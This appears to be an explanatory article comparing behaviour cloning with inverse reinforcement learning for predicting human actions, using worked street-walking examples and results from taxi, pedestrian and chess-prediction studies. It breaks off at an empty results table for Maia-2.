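# Predicting what a person will do: learning their policy, inferring their goals, and when planning helps

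## Two ways to predict what a person will do

Models of human behaviour predict what a person will do next. Engineers use them in robots that work beside people, in navigation software and in driving research. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) sorts these models into two families. One learns to imitate people from large amounts of recorded behaviour. The other assumes that the person has a certain goal and predicts that they will act more or less sensibly to achieve it.

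A person walking through a town may be heading for a café or the station, and two programs try to predict their next turn. One has a table of how often people were observed taking each street at each junction. The other has a map, a guess at the destination and a route-finder.

The table is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action a person may take in each situation. Here, the situation is the junction where the walker stands, plus the destination if the table records it, and the action is the street they choose. Behaviour cloning means learning a policy by supervised training on recorded situations and actions. Its simplest case is filling in such a table from records of where people stood and which way they turned.

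The program with the map needs more parts. Its map is a world model, a description of how actions change the situation. For example, it shows that following Mill Street from the church leads to the bridge. Its guess at the destination is a guess at the walker's goal. A program can compute with a goal once someone writes it as a reward function, which scores outcomes, for example by subtracting one point for every minute of walking until the café. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models taxi trips in Pittsburgh this way, with every stretch of road lowering the score until the taxi reaches its destination. Inferring the reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

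The route-finder is a planner, a procedure that takes a goal and a world model and returns actions or a policy. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, also apply the word to people. They call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour a planner, even if it does so badly. Both programs therefore end up with a policy for the walker, but they get it from different sources.

### From a goal to a probability

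A route-finder alone returns the best street, and people do not always take the best street. To get probabilities, the program first computes an action value, written Q: the total reward expected after taking a given action in a given situation and continuing towards the goal. Suppose the walker stands by the church, where Mill Street and Park Street begin. The café is three minutes away by Mill Street and five by Park Street, so for the café Q is −3 for Mill Street and −5 for Park Street. The station is eight minutes away by Mill Street and four by Park Street, which gives −8 and −4. The usual rule then makes better actions exponentially more likely:

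P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β · Q_g(s, a))

P(a | s, g) is the probability that a person with goal g, in situation s, takes action a. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The program computes the exponential for each street, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 the walker chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of taking the best street approaches one. Researchers call this rule noisy rationality, Boltzmann rationality or the Boltzmann rule.

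| Destination | Minutes by Mill Street | Minutes by Park Street | P(Mill Street) at β = 0.1 | at β = 1 | at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 3 | 5 | 55% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Station | 8 | 4 | 40% | 2% | under 0.001% |

The streets' relative probabilities depend only on differences in Q. At β = 1, a street is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one that takes two minutes longer, whether the whole walk takes five minutes or fifty. If the program assigns equal probability to the café and the station, it averages the two rows, which gives Mill Street a probability of 45% at β = 1.

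*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the Boltzmann rule's exponential form from the principle of maximum entropy. The derivation assumes only that the person's choices earn a satisfactory reward on average. Of all the probability distributions over choices that meet this condition, the Boltzmann rule gives the most spread out, so it adds no further assumption about how the person chooses. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the rule as the standard model of human decision-making, but proposes letting β vary from case to case with the expected reliability of the person's judgement.

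This derivation makes the rule a modest default, but it is not evidence that people's mistakes look like independent random noise, and often they do not. Laidlaw and Dragan describe a commuter with three routes to work who takes route A four days running, although route B is the best. If the goal is known and fixed, the Boltzmann rule still favours B on the fifth day, because under the rule each day's choice is independent of the earlier ones. A table recording the four choices of A would predict better. The rule also does not describe learning. A newcomer to the town will find shorter routes as the weeks pass, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models this by separately assuming that the person's estimate of Q approaches the true value over time.

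The formula above applies the exponential to each turn, while Ziebart and colleagues apply it to whole routes, which can give different probabilities. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first street, the turn-by-turn formula gives each first street 50%, so the two routes that share a street get 25% each and the third gets 50%. The whole-route formula gives each route a third. On taxi trips held back for testing, the whole-route formula gave the drivers' actual routes a higher probability, and its most likely route overlapped with 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the turn-by-turn formula. The gap is small enough that the simpler turn-by-turn formula will do for most of what follows.

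### Two ways to score a prediction

Move-matching accuracy is how often the model's top-ranked action is the one the person took. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action the person took, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gives 80% probability to the street the person took scores 0.22 on that turn, and one that gives it 1% scores 4.6.

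Accuracy and cross-entropy can rank models differently. Suppose a walker makes ten turns, each between two streets. Model A gives one street a 99.9% probability every time, and the walker takes that street nine times. Model B gives one street 80% every time, and the walker takes it eight times. A has the higher accuracy, 90% to 80%. But A's one miss adds 6.9 to its total loss, which brings its average cross-entropy to 0.69, about the same as giving each street 50%. B's is better, at 0.50. A suits a program that must commit to one guess. B suits a car that brakes according to the chance of someone stepping into the road, or at least the car should not rely on A's 99.9%.

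Disagreements between accuracy and cross-entropy tend to be smaller in real data. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) predicted taxi drivers' turns from the stretches of road they had just driven. Using up to five stretches rather than up to two raised accuracy from 86.0% to 86.2% but worsened cross-entropy from 0.319 to 0.321. Laidlaw and Dragan tested models on data from Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Most of the recorded actions were "stay" (doing nothing), so a model could score well just by giving that action a high probability. When they excluded those moments, their proposed model roughly matched behaviour cloning on cross-entropy but was slightly less accurate.

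### How much each predictor has to learn

Suppose the town has 100 junctions, any of which may be the destination. A table that covers every junction for every destination needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, each with a probability for every street. Ten observations per entry would require recording 100,000 turns, and more in practice, since few people walk to the obscure corners of town. The program with the route-finder needs one map, of perhaps 200 streets with their lengths, and the name of the destination. However, it takes more computation than the table, which only needs a lookup, because it has to work out the values of the streets for each new destination.

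The gap widens when street conditions can change. Whether to turn into Mill Street depends on whether the bridge beyond it is crowded, and on the state of the streets beyond that. If each of 200 streets can be open or closed, a table has to list 2^200 combinations, while a map needs only 200 marks, one for each street.

In a study of taxi drivers, the table had too little data. Ziebart and colleagues collected data on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh cab drivers and tested predictions on 55,725 turns. Their tables recorded the destination as a cell in a grid of the city, with both coarse and fine grids tested. They compared these tables with a planner that used the exact destination and road preferences learned from the same drivers.

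| Predictor | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% | 0.781 |
| Table, destination ignored (one cell) | 85.8% | 0.322 |
| Table, 10 × 10 cells | 83.5% | 0.327 |
| Table, 100 × 100 cells | 73.1% | 0.416 |
| Table, 2000 × 2000 cells | 59.3% | 0.551 |
| Planner | 91.0% | 0.240 |
| Planner with time of day and traffic reports | 93.2% | 0.201 |

A more exact destination made the table's predictions worse, because few earlier trips through a junction had ended in the same small cell. With unlimited data, the extra precision could only have helped. The planner predicted better, even though it had an adjustable cost to learn for each of more than 300,000 stretches of road, because every trip helped to set the same costs, wherever it ended.

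These figures are evidence against look-up tables, which are the least compact way to store a policy. A neural network trained by behaviour cloning can treat neighbouring destinations alike, so it does not need a separate entry for each pair. The 2008 taxi study did not test how far this closes the gap.

### Closing a road

Now the council closes Mill Street just beyond the bridge. A walker who turns into it by the church will reach the barrier, turn back and take nine minutes to reach the café instead of three. The program with the map deletes the blocked stretch and runs the route-finder again, without any observations of people walking around the closure. Q for Mill Street drops from −3 to −9, and at β = 1 the predicted chance that a café-goer takes it falls from 88% to 2%.

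The table still has its old entry of, say, 88%. An engineer can fix it at the barrier by removing the blocked street and rescaling the remaining probabilities. This doesn't correct the entries for earlier junctions, where a walker who knew about the barrier would already turn off. Those entries become accurate only as new observations come in. The course notes *Imitation Learning* describe the same problem for a car that memorises an expert's turns and then arrives at an intersection the expert never visited.

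Several groups built predictors around planning because of this advantage. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) wanted robots to anticipate where people on foot would go. They learned how strongly pedestrians seem to prefer or avoid features of their surroundings, so that the predictions would carry over to a changed or different place. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) proposed that people predict each other in much the same way, by inferring a person's goal and using it to work out what that person will do when the obstacles move.

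But the 2% is correct only if the walker knows about the closure. Someone who hasn't heard will turn into Mill Street as usual, and the outdated table will predict this better than a planner with an up-to-date city map, which can be confidently wrong. To predict a person, a planner has to use the map the person has in mind, including its mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) say that the distance between the Q a person acts on and the true Q partly reflects how accurate the person's beliefs are.

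### Predicting, helping and outperforming

Suppose a walker always takes Park Street to the café, even though Mill Street has reopened and is two minutes shorter. A predictor should put nearly all its probability on Park Street. A program meant to get there faster than the walker should choose Mill Street. What a helper should do depends on why the walker takes the longer route. It should mention Mill Street if the walker doesn't know it has reopened, but not if the walker prefers Park Street for its trees. The table predicts the walker's route perfectly but doesn't show the reason for it.

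Work on robots that share control with a person treats predicting and helping as two jobs. In Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, the robot has to predict which goal the user has in mind and also assist in reaching it. Laidlaw and Dragan's results in Overcooked separate all three tasks. A policy trained by playing with copies of itself, which aims at the best possible play, predicted people's moves no better than chance. The policy cloned from people's games predicted them far better. As a partner, though, the cloned policy did worse than one trained to respond to it, in all three kitchens they tried. (The human partner in that last test was itself a simulation, cloned from other recorded games.)

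*Imitation Learning* suggests that a system that learns an expert's intent might outperform the expert. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objects that someone must first separate the good parts of human decisions from the bad, and he sees no clear guidance on how to do this. A system that only predicts what a person will do doesn't need this separation, because it has to reproduce both.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, took up the question because a system trained to do what people would do, or what they would approve of, needs a way to predict them. The method of prediction affects how such a system fails. A system that imitates recorded choices makes mistakes in situations the records don't cover, while one that plans from an inferred goal may competently pursue the wrong goal. Christiano's 2015 essay *Learn policies or goals?* responds to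 colleagues who argued that goals are easier to learn because a goal and a world model are often the simplest description of a policy.

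## The case for inferring the goal and planning from it

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) made the same argument fifteen years before Christiano's essay, calling the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's introduction to the field, *Learning from humans*, quotes the line and applies it to self-driving cars. It says that an engineer who has the right reward function needs no details of how people drive, because standard methods will then find a good policy. That works for a car that only has to drive well, but a program that predicts drivers has to get right how they actually drive. For prediction, the argument therefore has to be that inferring the goal is an easier way to learn those details.

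The walker's destination is easier in this sense because it replaces thousands of table entries and stays the same when a street closes. Supporters add that evidence about a goal can come from behaviour in unrelated settings. Suppose a program detects that the walker has bought a train ticket on their phone. The station becomes a likelier destination, and the route-finder uses this to update the probabilities for every junction in town. An engineer could add a column to the table for ticket buyers, but would then need records of ticket buyers at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues used a modest form of this idea when they pooled taxi trips to different destinations. If people's preferences change with the errand, for example if they avoid hills only when carrying shopping, pooling the trips will produce errors.

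### Working backwards from turns to a destination

Inverse planning uses Bayes' rule and a planner to infer which goal best explains the observed actions. For each candidate goal g, the program multiplies the probability it gave the goal beforehand by the probability that someone with that goal would have acted as the person did:

P(g | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, g) · P(g)

Suppose the walker reaches a junction where turning right instead of left adds two minutes to the walk to the café and takes two minutes off the walk to the station. The program starts with even odds on the two destinations and uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Under this rule, a walker going to the station turns right with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.881, and one going to the café turns right with probability 0.119.

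The walker turns right. Since the starting odds were even, the probability that the station is the goal is now 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.119) = 0.881. The walker turns right again at a second junction of the same kind, and the probability rises to 0.881² / (0.881² + 0.119²) = 0.982.

To predict the next turn, the program shouldn't simply pick the likeliest destination and plan for it. It should average over both. After one right turn, the chance of another right at the next such junction is

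0.881 × 0.881 + 0.119 × 0.119 = 0.790

| Turns seen so far | P(station) | P(café) | P(right) at the next such junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Right | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.790 |
| Right, right | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.867 |
| Right, left | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The prediction can never exceed 0.881, however many right turns the program is given, because even a walker heading for the station sometimes takes the worse street.

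The program raised its probability of another right turn from 0.500 to 0.790 without any record of people at these junctions. With enough records, a behaviour-cloned model could reach the same figure if its inputs included the previous turn. It would learn that people who have just turned right tend to turn right again, without representing the station at all. Inverse planning has the advantage here of needing less data, but that advantage depends on having the right β. At β = 0.1, one right turn raises the probability of the station only to 0.55 and that of another right turn to 0.505. At β = 3, the same turn raises them to 0.998 and 0.995, so a program that overestimates how reliably people choose will settle on a destination after one careless turn.

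Ziebart and colleagues did the same calculation for whole routes. For each destination, they added up the exponentiated rewards of all routes there from the taxi's current position and divided by the same sum from the start of the trip. This ratio is low for a destination the taxi has driven away from, because the taxi has left all the good routes there. They then multiplied the ratio by how often trips ended at that destination. In one of their examples, with five possible destinations, a taxi drives west, which makes the three eastern destinations improbable. The relative probabilities of the other two depend mostly on how popular each one is.

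Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in 2005 that people also predict each other's actions by inferring a goal and planning from it. That would explain how an onlooker can guess where a stranger is going after a turn or two. But this would only be evidence about how the onlooker reasons, since the stranger might still be walking out of habit.

### Learning what people care about

So far the program has been given the walker's rule for scoring routes, which takes off one point per minute. Real walkers may also dislike hills or busy roads, and the program has to estimate how much. Ziebart and colleagues developed maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to do this from recorded routes.

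They describe a route, written ζ, by a list of counts f_ζ called features, such as the minutes it takes and the number of busy roads it crosses. Each feature has a weight, and θ stands for the list of weights. The reward of a route is θᵀf_ζ, which means multiplying each count by its weight and adding up the results. The probability of a route is then

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θᵀf_ζ) / Z(θ)

This is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole routes, and Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all possible routes. The method looks for the weights that give the recorded routes the highest probability. It starts from a guess and repeatedly moves the weights along the gradient, the direction in which the average log-probability L of the recorded routes rises fastest:

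∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ

Here f̃ is the average feature counts over the recorded routes, and the sum is the expected feature counts under the model's current weights. So the gradient is the observed counts minus the expected counts.

Suppose two routes to the café take equally long, but one crosses no busy roads and the other crosses two. In the records, 80% of walkers take the route without crossings, so the observed average is 0.4 crossings per walk. With a weight of zero on crossings, the model assigns each route a probability of 50%, and the expected average is 1.0. The gradient is the observed average minus the expected one, 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. Adding this to the weight makes it −0.6 and lowers the expected average to 0.46. Recalculating the gradient and repeating the step lowers it to 0.42. The weight eventually converges to −0.69, where the two averages match. If a minute of walking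 lowers a route's score by one point, these walkers treat a crossing as about as bad as 42 seconds of walking.

The expected average is easy to compute for two routes, but the number of routes through a city grows exponentially with their length, so no program can list them all. Ziebart and colleagues compute the average in two passes. The backward pass starts at the destination and calculates, for each junction, the total weight of all routes from there to the destination. The probability of taking a street from a junction is the share of that total belonging to routes that begin with that street. The forward pass starts at the beginning of the trip and uses these probabilities to calculate how often a driver would use each stretch of road. Multiplying these frequencies by each stretch's features and summing the results gives the expected feature counts.

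The backward pass is a planner, since it takes a goal and a map and returns a policy. The program must rerun it after every change to the weights, so planning is part of training as well as prediction. If each action has only one possible outcome, L has no false peaks, so small steps uphill lead to the best weights. When outcomes are random, the 2008 method needs an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on what people do. A later version, maximum causal entropy, lets each choice depend only on what the person could have seen by then. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of the problem.

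Once the averages agree, a program that acts on the learned policy earns as much reward as the people it learned from, whatever their true weights on those features. This guarantee is useful for building a robot that will act, but less so for predicting what a particular person will do. If four walkers in five never cross a busy road and the fifth always does, the fitted model gives each of them a 20% chance of taking the route with the crossings. That is the correct rate for the group, but each walker's actual chance is either 0% or 100%.

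### What the taxis and pedestrians showed

The taxi experiment used 22 features, which recorded the miles driven on roads of each type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. Ziebart and colleagues trained on about 1,850 trips and tested on 7,403 others, giving each model the trip's start and end points. They compared their method with three others. The first assumed that drivers take the fastest route. The second, maximum margin planning, fitted weights to make the recorded routes score better than every other route by a clear margin. The third applied the Boltzmann rule at each turn.

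| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance right | Average log-probability of the actual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | n/a |
| Boltzmann rule at each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

A route-finder that had learned nothing about taxi drivers got 72.4% of the distance right. Learning their preferences added about six percentage points, so most of the success came from knowing the map and the destination. The gap in log-probability between the last two rows means the whole-route model typically gave the actual route nearly three times the probability that the other model did.

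All four models plan, so the table can't show whether planning beats learning a policy directly. The evidence that it does is the comparison in the first section, where the planner clearly outperformed look-up tables, a weak baseline. But the 22 weights do support the claim that a goal-based description of behavior can be short. Using these weights, a map, a small penalty for each stretch of road and a destination, the program predicted at least 90% of the distance correctly on more than half the trips. Because the weights describe kinds of road rather than particular roads, the program can also apply them to a road that no driver in the records used.

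In 2009, Ziebart and colleagues applied the same principle to people on foot. Their robot used its predictions to plan a path that balanced arriving quickly against staying out of people's way, and they reported that the predictions improved the result. In *Goal-Directed Pedestrian Prediction* (2015), Rehder and Kloeden, who wanted cars to anticipate pedestrians, also treated a pedestrian's destination as unknown. They inferred it, which turned prediction into a planning problem.

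More recent motion forecasting models can estimate a person's goal without using a planner. *Goal Driven Long Term Trajectory Prediction* (2021) notes that a model which predicts a path step by step accumulates errors, so it needs an estimate of where the pedestrian intends to go. Its neural network combines a channel that estimates the goal and its effect on the path with another that generates the path. The paper contrasts this design with conventional planning-based methods. If such networks predict well, that supports the claim that goals carry useful information, but not the stronger claim that a predictor should run an explicit planner.

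### Is the goal really the shorter description?

In support of Ng and Russell's claim about succinctness, Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) proved in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that simple rules and a simple reward can produce a very complicated best policy. Their proof uses a game whose description fits on a page.

The game's state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, such as 0.10110. Pressing button A doubles the number and drops the whole-number part, which moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first. Button B does the same and then adds 2^−H, where H is roughly how many steps ahead still matter to the player. The player earns a point whenever the first digit is 1, and pressing B subtracts a small amount from the score.

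Ignoring carried digits, pressing B flips the digit that stood in place H + 1 before the press. After H steps that digit reaches the front, where it earns a point if it is a 1. The best policy is therefore to press B exactly when the digit in place H + 1 is 0. For H = 4, this is the fifth digit, which changes every 1/32 of the way from 0 to 1, so a graph of the best button against the number has 32 pieces. For H = 20 it has 2²¹ pieces, about 2.1 million. The rules of the game can be graphed with at most three straight lines for each button, whatever H is.

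Approximating the policy doesn't help much. Dong and colleagues proved that for a policy made of linear pieces to earn even 92% of the best possible reward, the number of pieces must grow exponentially with the horizon H. A neural network with a fixed number of layers would have to become exponentially wide. A program that uses the rules to plan ahead avoids this problem because it computes only the part of the policy it needs at the moment.

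They also checked how often such gaps arise without careful design. Of 1,000 randomly generated games with rules of at most four pieces and a horizon of ten steps, 8.6% had best policies with more than 100 pieces. With a generator built to make the rules fluctuate more, 68.7% of games had best policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

These results depend on how one measures complexity. "Press B when digit H + 1 is 0" describes the policy completely and is about as short as the rules. The policy needs millions of pieces only if the learner has to build it from straight lines, as a shallow network does. The same paper reports a search for realistic simulated robot tasks whose best action values a large enough network couldn't represent, and the search found none. The paper also notes that the comparison can go the other way. A world model that predicts a town's weather, shop windows and passing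 dogs will be far more complicated than the policy of someone who just walks to the café.

*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) proves a related result about Q. In its simplest example, a player faces a row of n switches, flips any two at each step and earns points while all are off. Flipping two switches never changes whether the number of "on" switches is odd or even, so the player can succeed only if an even number are on at the start. Computing Q therefore requires telling odd from even. A circuit of simple logic gates with a fixed number of layers needs exponentially many gates to do this as n grows, but a small circuit of the same kind can compute the game's rules.

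However, the best policy in this game is simply to switch off any two switches that are on. When an odd number are on, every action fails, so this policy is as good as any other. A program could easily learn the policy directly, and would have trouble only if it tried to learn Q.

How hard the policy is to represent depends on the world. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs two families of worlds that show this. In the first, the player looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. The rules and the reward are simple because a proposed answer is easy to check. But finding an answer is hard, and representing the best policy is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. In the second family, the best policy is as simple as the rules, and only Q is complicated.

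These theorems all concern the best possible policy, which people don't follow. Suppose someone playing the game of binary digits with H = 20 always presses A. Their policy has one piece. A program that knows the rules and the reward and assumes perfect planning will predict B for half of all numbers, and will be wrong each time. To predict this player, the description has to include how they actually plan, along with the goal and the rules. For prediction, we need to compare the length of this fuller description with that of the person's own policy, and theorems about optimal play don't establish which is shorter. The policy may well be shorter for a commuter who has walked the same streets for ten years, but it is hard to find a shorter description than the 22 weights for a taxi driver who gets a new destination with every passenger.

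Some patterns of behaviour can't be captured by the usual kind of reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Littman, Precup, Singh and colleagues (2021) proved that such patterns exist for several natural kinds of task. For example, a walker might take a two-stage walk, with a choice of river or hill path in each stage and a meeting point in between. The walker is happy with river-river or hill-hill but dislikes mixing them. If both unmixed walks score M, the two mixed walks can't both score less than M, because together they cover the same four stretches and so their scores also add up to 2M. An engineer can fix this by including the walker's first path in the description of the halfway point, but this makes the description longer.

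### When it pays to learn the reward first

A short description is useful only if a program can find it in the data. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked when learning a reward first makes that easier. They studied language models trained on records of which of two answers people preferred. A developer can adjust the language model directly to make preferred answers more likely, or first train a reward model that scores answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

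Swamy and colleagues found that training a reward model first, and then using it to train the policy, worked better than training the policy directly on the records of people's preferences. On a text summarisation task judged by another language model, the reward model raised the win rate by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gain stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the records it came from. They also proved that both methods end with the same policy if the reward models and policies are equally expressive and training finds the exact optimum.

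They explain the gain by the difference between judging summaries and writing them. If a function that judges summaries well is simpler than a policy that writes them well, and the network learns simple functions from fewer examples, then it will learn to judge well from limited data. The second stage of training then only has to search among policies that are best under some simple judging function. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as a larger one.

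They then tried to make the advantage disappear. It fell to about one percentage point when the summaries were only two words long, which left hardly any writing to do. It vanished when they scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. A perfect judge would then have to store all the reference summaries, and anything that stored them could simply write them out.

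A single choice between tea and coffee doesn't meet the condition about length, so a goal-based program has no advantage in predicting it. The reward for tea is just the logarithm of how often the walker picks tea, up to a constant. The advantage comes when a long chain of actions serves one simple goal. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze, where a few routes to the exit are enough to show what the reward is, while learning the policy requires evidence about the right direction in every cell. They also expect the advantage to disappear with unlimited data. Their experiments measured the quality of summaries, however, so applying these conditions to predicting people is an analogy, plausible only where people pursue a simple goal over many steps.

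### Costs, and the replies to them

A planner needs a world model. Supporters argue that one often exists already, and that a single map serves everyone in a town. Garzón, Garzón-Ramos and colleagues took this furthest in *Pedestrian trajectory prediction in large infrastructures*. Their system needs only a map, the pedestrian's starting position and a set of possible goals, with no recordings of pedestrians. It plans routes to the goals and compares them with the path it observes. This suits a surveillance robot on a new site, where there are no recordings from which to clone a policy. The supporters' case is weaker for a negotiation or a family argument, where no such model exists and the program would have to learn how each remark changes the situation before it could plan.

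Planning is also slow. The Pittsburgh road network has about 900,000 moves from one stretch of road to the next. If each of the 1,850 training trips has its own destination, going through the trips once can require 1,850 runs of the planner, and training goes through them many times. Ziebart and colleagues reduced the computation by considering only a fixed set of reasonably good routes. This is sensible for taxis, but it excludes poor routes, such as those taken by a driver who gets lost.

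Another reply is to plan only a few steps ahead and use a learned estimate of Q for everything beyond. In the game of binary digits, Dong and colleagues showed that each further step of planning halves the number of pieces the learned estimate needs. In one of their randomly generated games, planning three steps ahead was enough to earn nearly the best possible reward. Trying every sequence of k presses takes 2^k attempts, so the method is practical only when k is small. Dong and colleagues were trying to play well, whereas a predictor would have to match the number of steps to how far the person looks ahead.

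Finally, someone has to list the candidate goals, and a program with an incomplete list can assign a high probability to the wrong goal. Suppose the walker is going to the library, and both streets at every junction are equally good ways to get there. The walker will turn right at both of the first two junctions one time in four. If the program's list contains only the café and the station, it will then assign the station a probability of 0.98 and the next right turn a probability of 0.867, when the true probability is 0.5.

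Adding the library to the list, with equal starting odds for all three goals, brings the probability of the station down to 75% and that of a right turn next to 0.779. The program is still too confident, but it can now recover. If a walker alternates right and left over four junctions, the library reaches 74%, whereas with the shorter list, the program would still give even odds to two wrong answers. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir avoid a hand-written list by spreading probability over a space of reward functions, combining prior knowledge with evidence from a person's actions. But the program has to run the planner for each reward function it tests, so a longer list of goals also makes planning slower. The engineer also still decides which features the reward can depend on. If those features are minutes and busy crossings, no weights will describe a walker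 who is following a friend.

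## The case for learning the person's behaviour directly

A program that learns to predict turns directly from records can predict the walker who is following a friend, as long as the records show which way the friend went. It only has to learn that this walker turns left when the person ahead does, which takes no concept of friendship or list of goals. Supporters of behaviour cloning argue from cases like this one. They train a predictor on actions, without a theory of why people act, because it is scored on how well it predicts actions.

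Inverse reinforcement learning can also fit recorded behaviour, as when Ziebart and colleagues chose the weights that made the drivers' routes most probable. But their method can only produce policies that a planner would return for some set of weights, and people's habits may not be among them. Suppose 70% of walkers turn left at a junction because left used to be quicker, although it is now two minutes longer. If the program scores routes by minutes alone, the Boltzmann rule can assign left a probability of at most 50%, at β = 0, while a cloned policy can assign it 70%.

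Cross-entropy puts a price on the difference. If p is the true probability of each action and q is the model's, then

average cross-entropy = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows p. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using q instead. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. At this junction H(p) is 0.611, and the planner's closest fit adds 0.082. More records will not reduce that extra loss, because the planner cannot represent the behaviour they record. The clone's extra loss comes only from its limited sample, and is roughly 1/(2N) after N observations, or 0.025 after 20.

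With enough data from the right situations, a flexible clone predicts better than any planner whose assumptions are wrong. The smaller the planner's error, the more data the clone needs. Collecting twenty observations at every junction for every destination would take many walks, so a planner that is only slightly wrong may predict better for a long time. An engineer could also improve the planner by adding a feature for streets that used to be quicker, but would first have to think of that feature.

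### How behaviour cloning works

The data are N pairs of a situation s and the action a that a person took in it. A neural network with adjustable parameters θ receives the situation and returns one number for each available action. The exponential step from the Boltzmann rule turns these numbers into probabilities, written π_θ(a | s). Training looks for the parameters that maximise the average log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

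L(θ) = (1/N) Σ log π_θ(a_i | s_i)

This is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, so the program trains on the same quantity that will later score it.

At the junction above, an untrained network might give left a probability of 50%. The gradient of L with respect to the network's number for "left" is the observed frequency minus the predicted one, 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so training raises that number until the prediction reaches 70%. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning has a gradient of the same form, but has to run a planner to compute the model's expectation. Here the expectation is the network's current output, so each step takes little compute and training needs no map. Because all situations share the same parameters, a step that corrects one junction also shifts the predictions for junctions that look similar, which helps only if people behave similarly there.

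This procedure doesn't require everyone to follow the same policy. Suppose four walkers in five turn left 90% of the time at junctions of a certain kind, and the fifth turns left only 10% of the time. A network that receives only the current junction as input will give left a probability of 74%, the average for the crowd. It can predict better if it also receives the walker's last turn. Among people who have just turned right, 69% belong to the minority, so the frequency of left at the next such junction is 35%. After two rights it is 14%. As with the walker heading for the café or the station, the network can learn these frequencies from the records without using Bayes' rule. An engineer who knows something about the person in advance, such as their age or skill, can add that as an input too.

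### Predicting chess moves

Chess should favour the planner, because the rules are a perfect world model, almost everyone is trying to win, and programs that plan have beaten the best human players for two decades. The free website Lichess also provides the data that cloning needs. It publishes its players' games, with every move and each player's rating, which goes up with wins and down with losses. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) puts the average Lichess rating at 1525.

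They trained nine neural networks, together called Maia, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900. Each was trained on 12 million games between people in its band. The network takes the position and the last six moves by each player, and predicts the move a person is most likely to play, without trying out any continuations. For testing, they took 10,000 other games from each band. They dropped the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions per band.

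Stockfish, then the computer chess champion, searches through possible continuations. On these positions it chose the human's move 33% to 41% of the time. Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself, reached 46% at best. The Maia networks matched the human's move 46% to 53% of the time, and each did best on players rated close to those it had learned from.

A planner that looks fewer moves ahead loses more games, but not through the mistakes that people make, so limiting its search is a poor way to imitate weaker players. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried Stockfish at 15 search depths and found that the strong versions predicted players at almost every level better than the weakened ones did. Maia predicted both people's blunders and their good moves better than Leela did.

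Neither engine was a fair test of goal-based prediction, though, because their programmers built them to win and nobody fitted their evaluation of positions or their error rate to human games. The result is evidence against predicting people by assuming strong play, or a weakened version of it, but it doesn't show how well a planner fitted to people would do. Giving Maia a small amount of search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, although later work found ways to add search without this loss.

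### One network for every level of skill

Nine separate networks cannot learn from each other, and their predictions can change abruptly from one rating band to the next. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input and was trained on 169 million games, containing 9.1 billion positions. The ratings are grouped into 11 categories, and the network learns a list of numbers to represent each one (*Playing Dumb*, 2026). Changing the category changes the predicted move while the position and the network's weights stay the same.

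Tang and colleagues compared the models on the positions from the first Maia tests. The table gives the percentage of moves predicted correctly.

| Model | Rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
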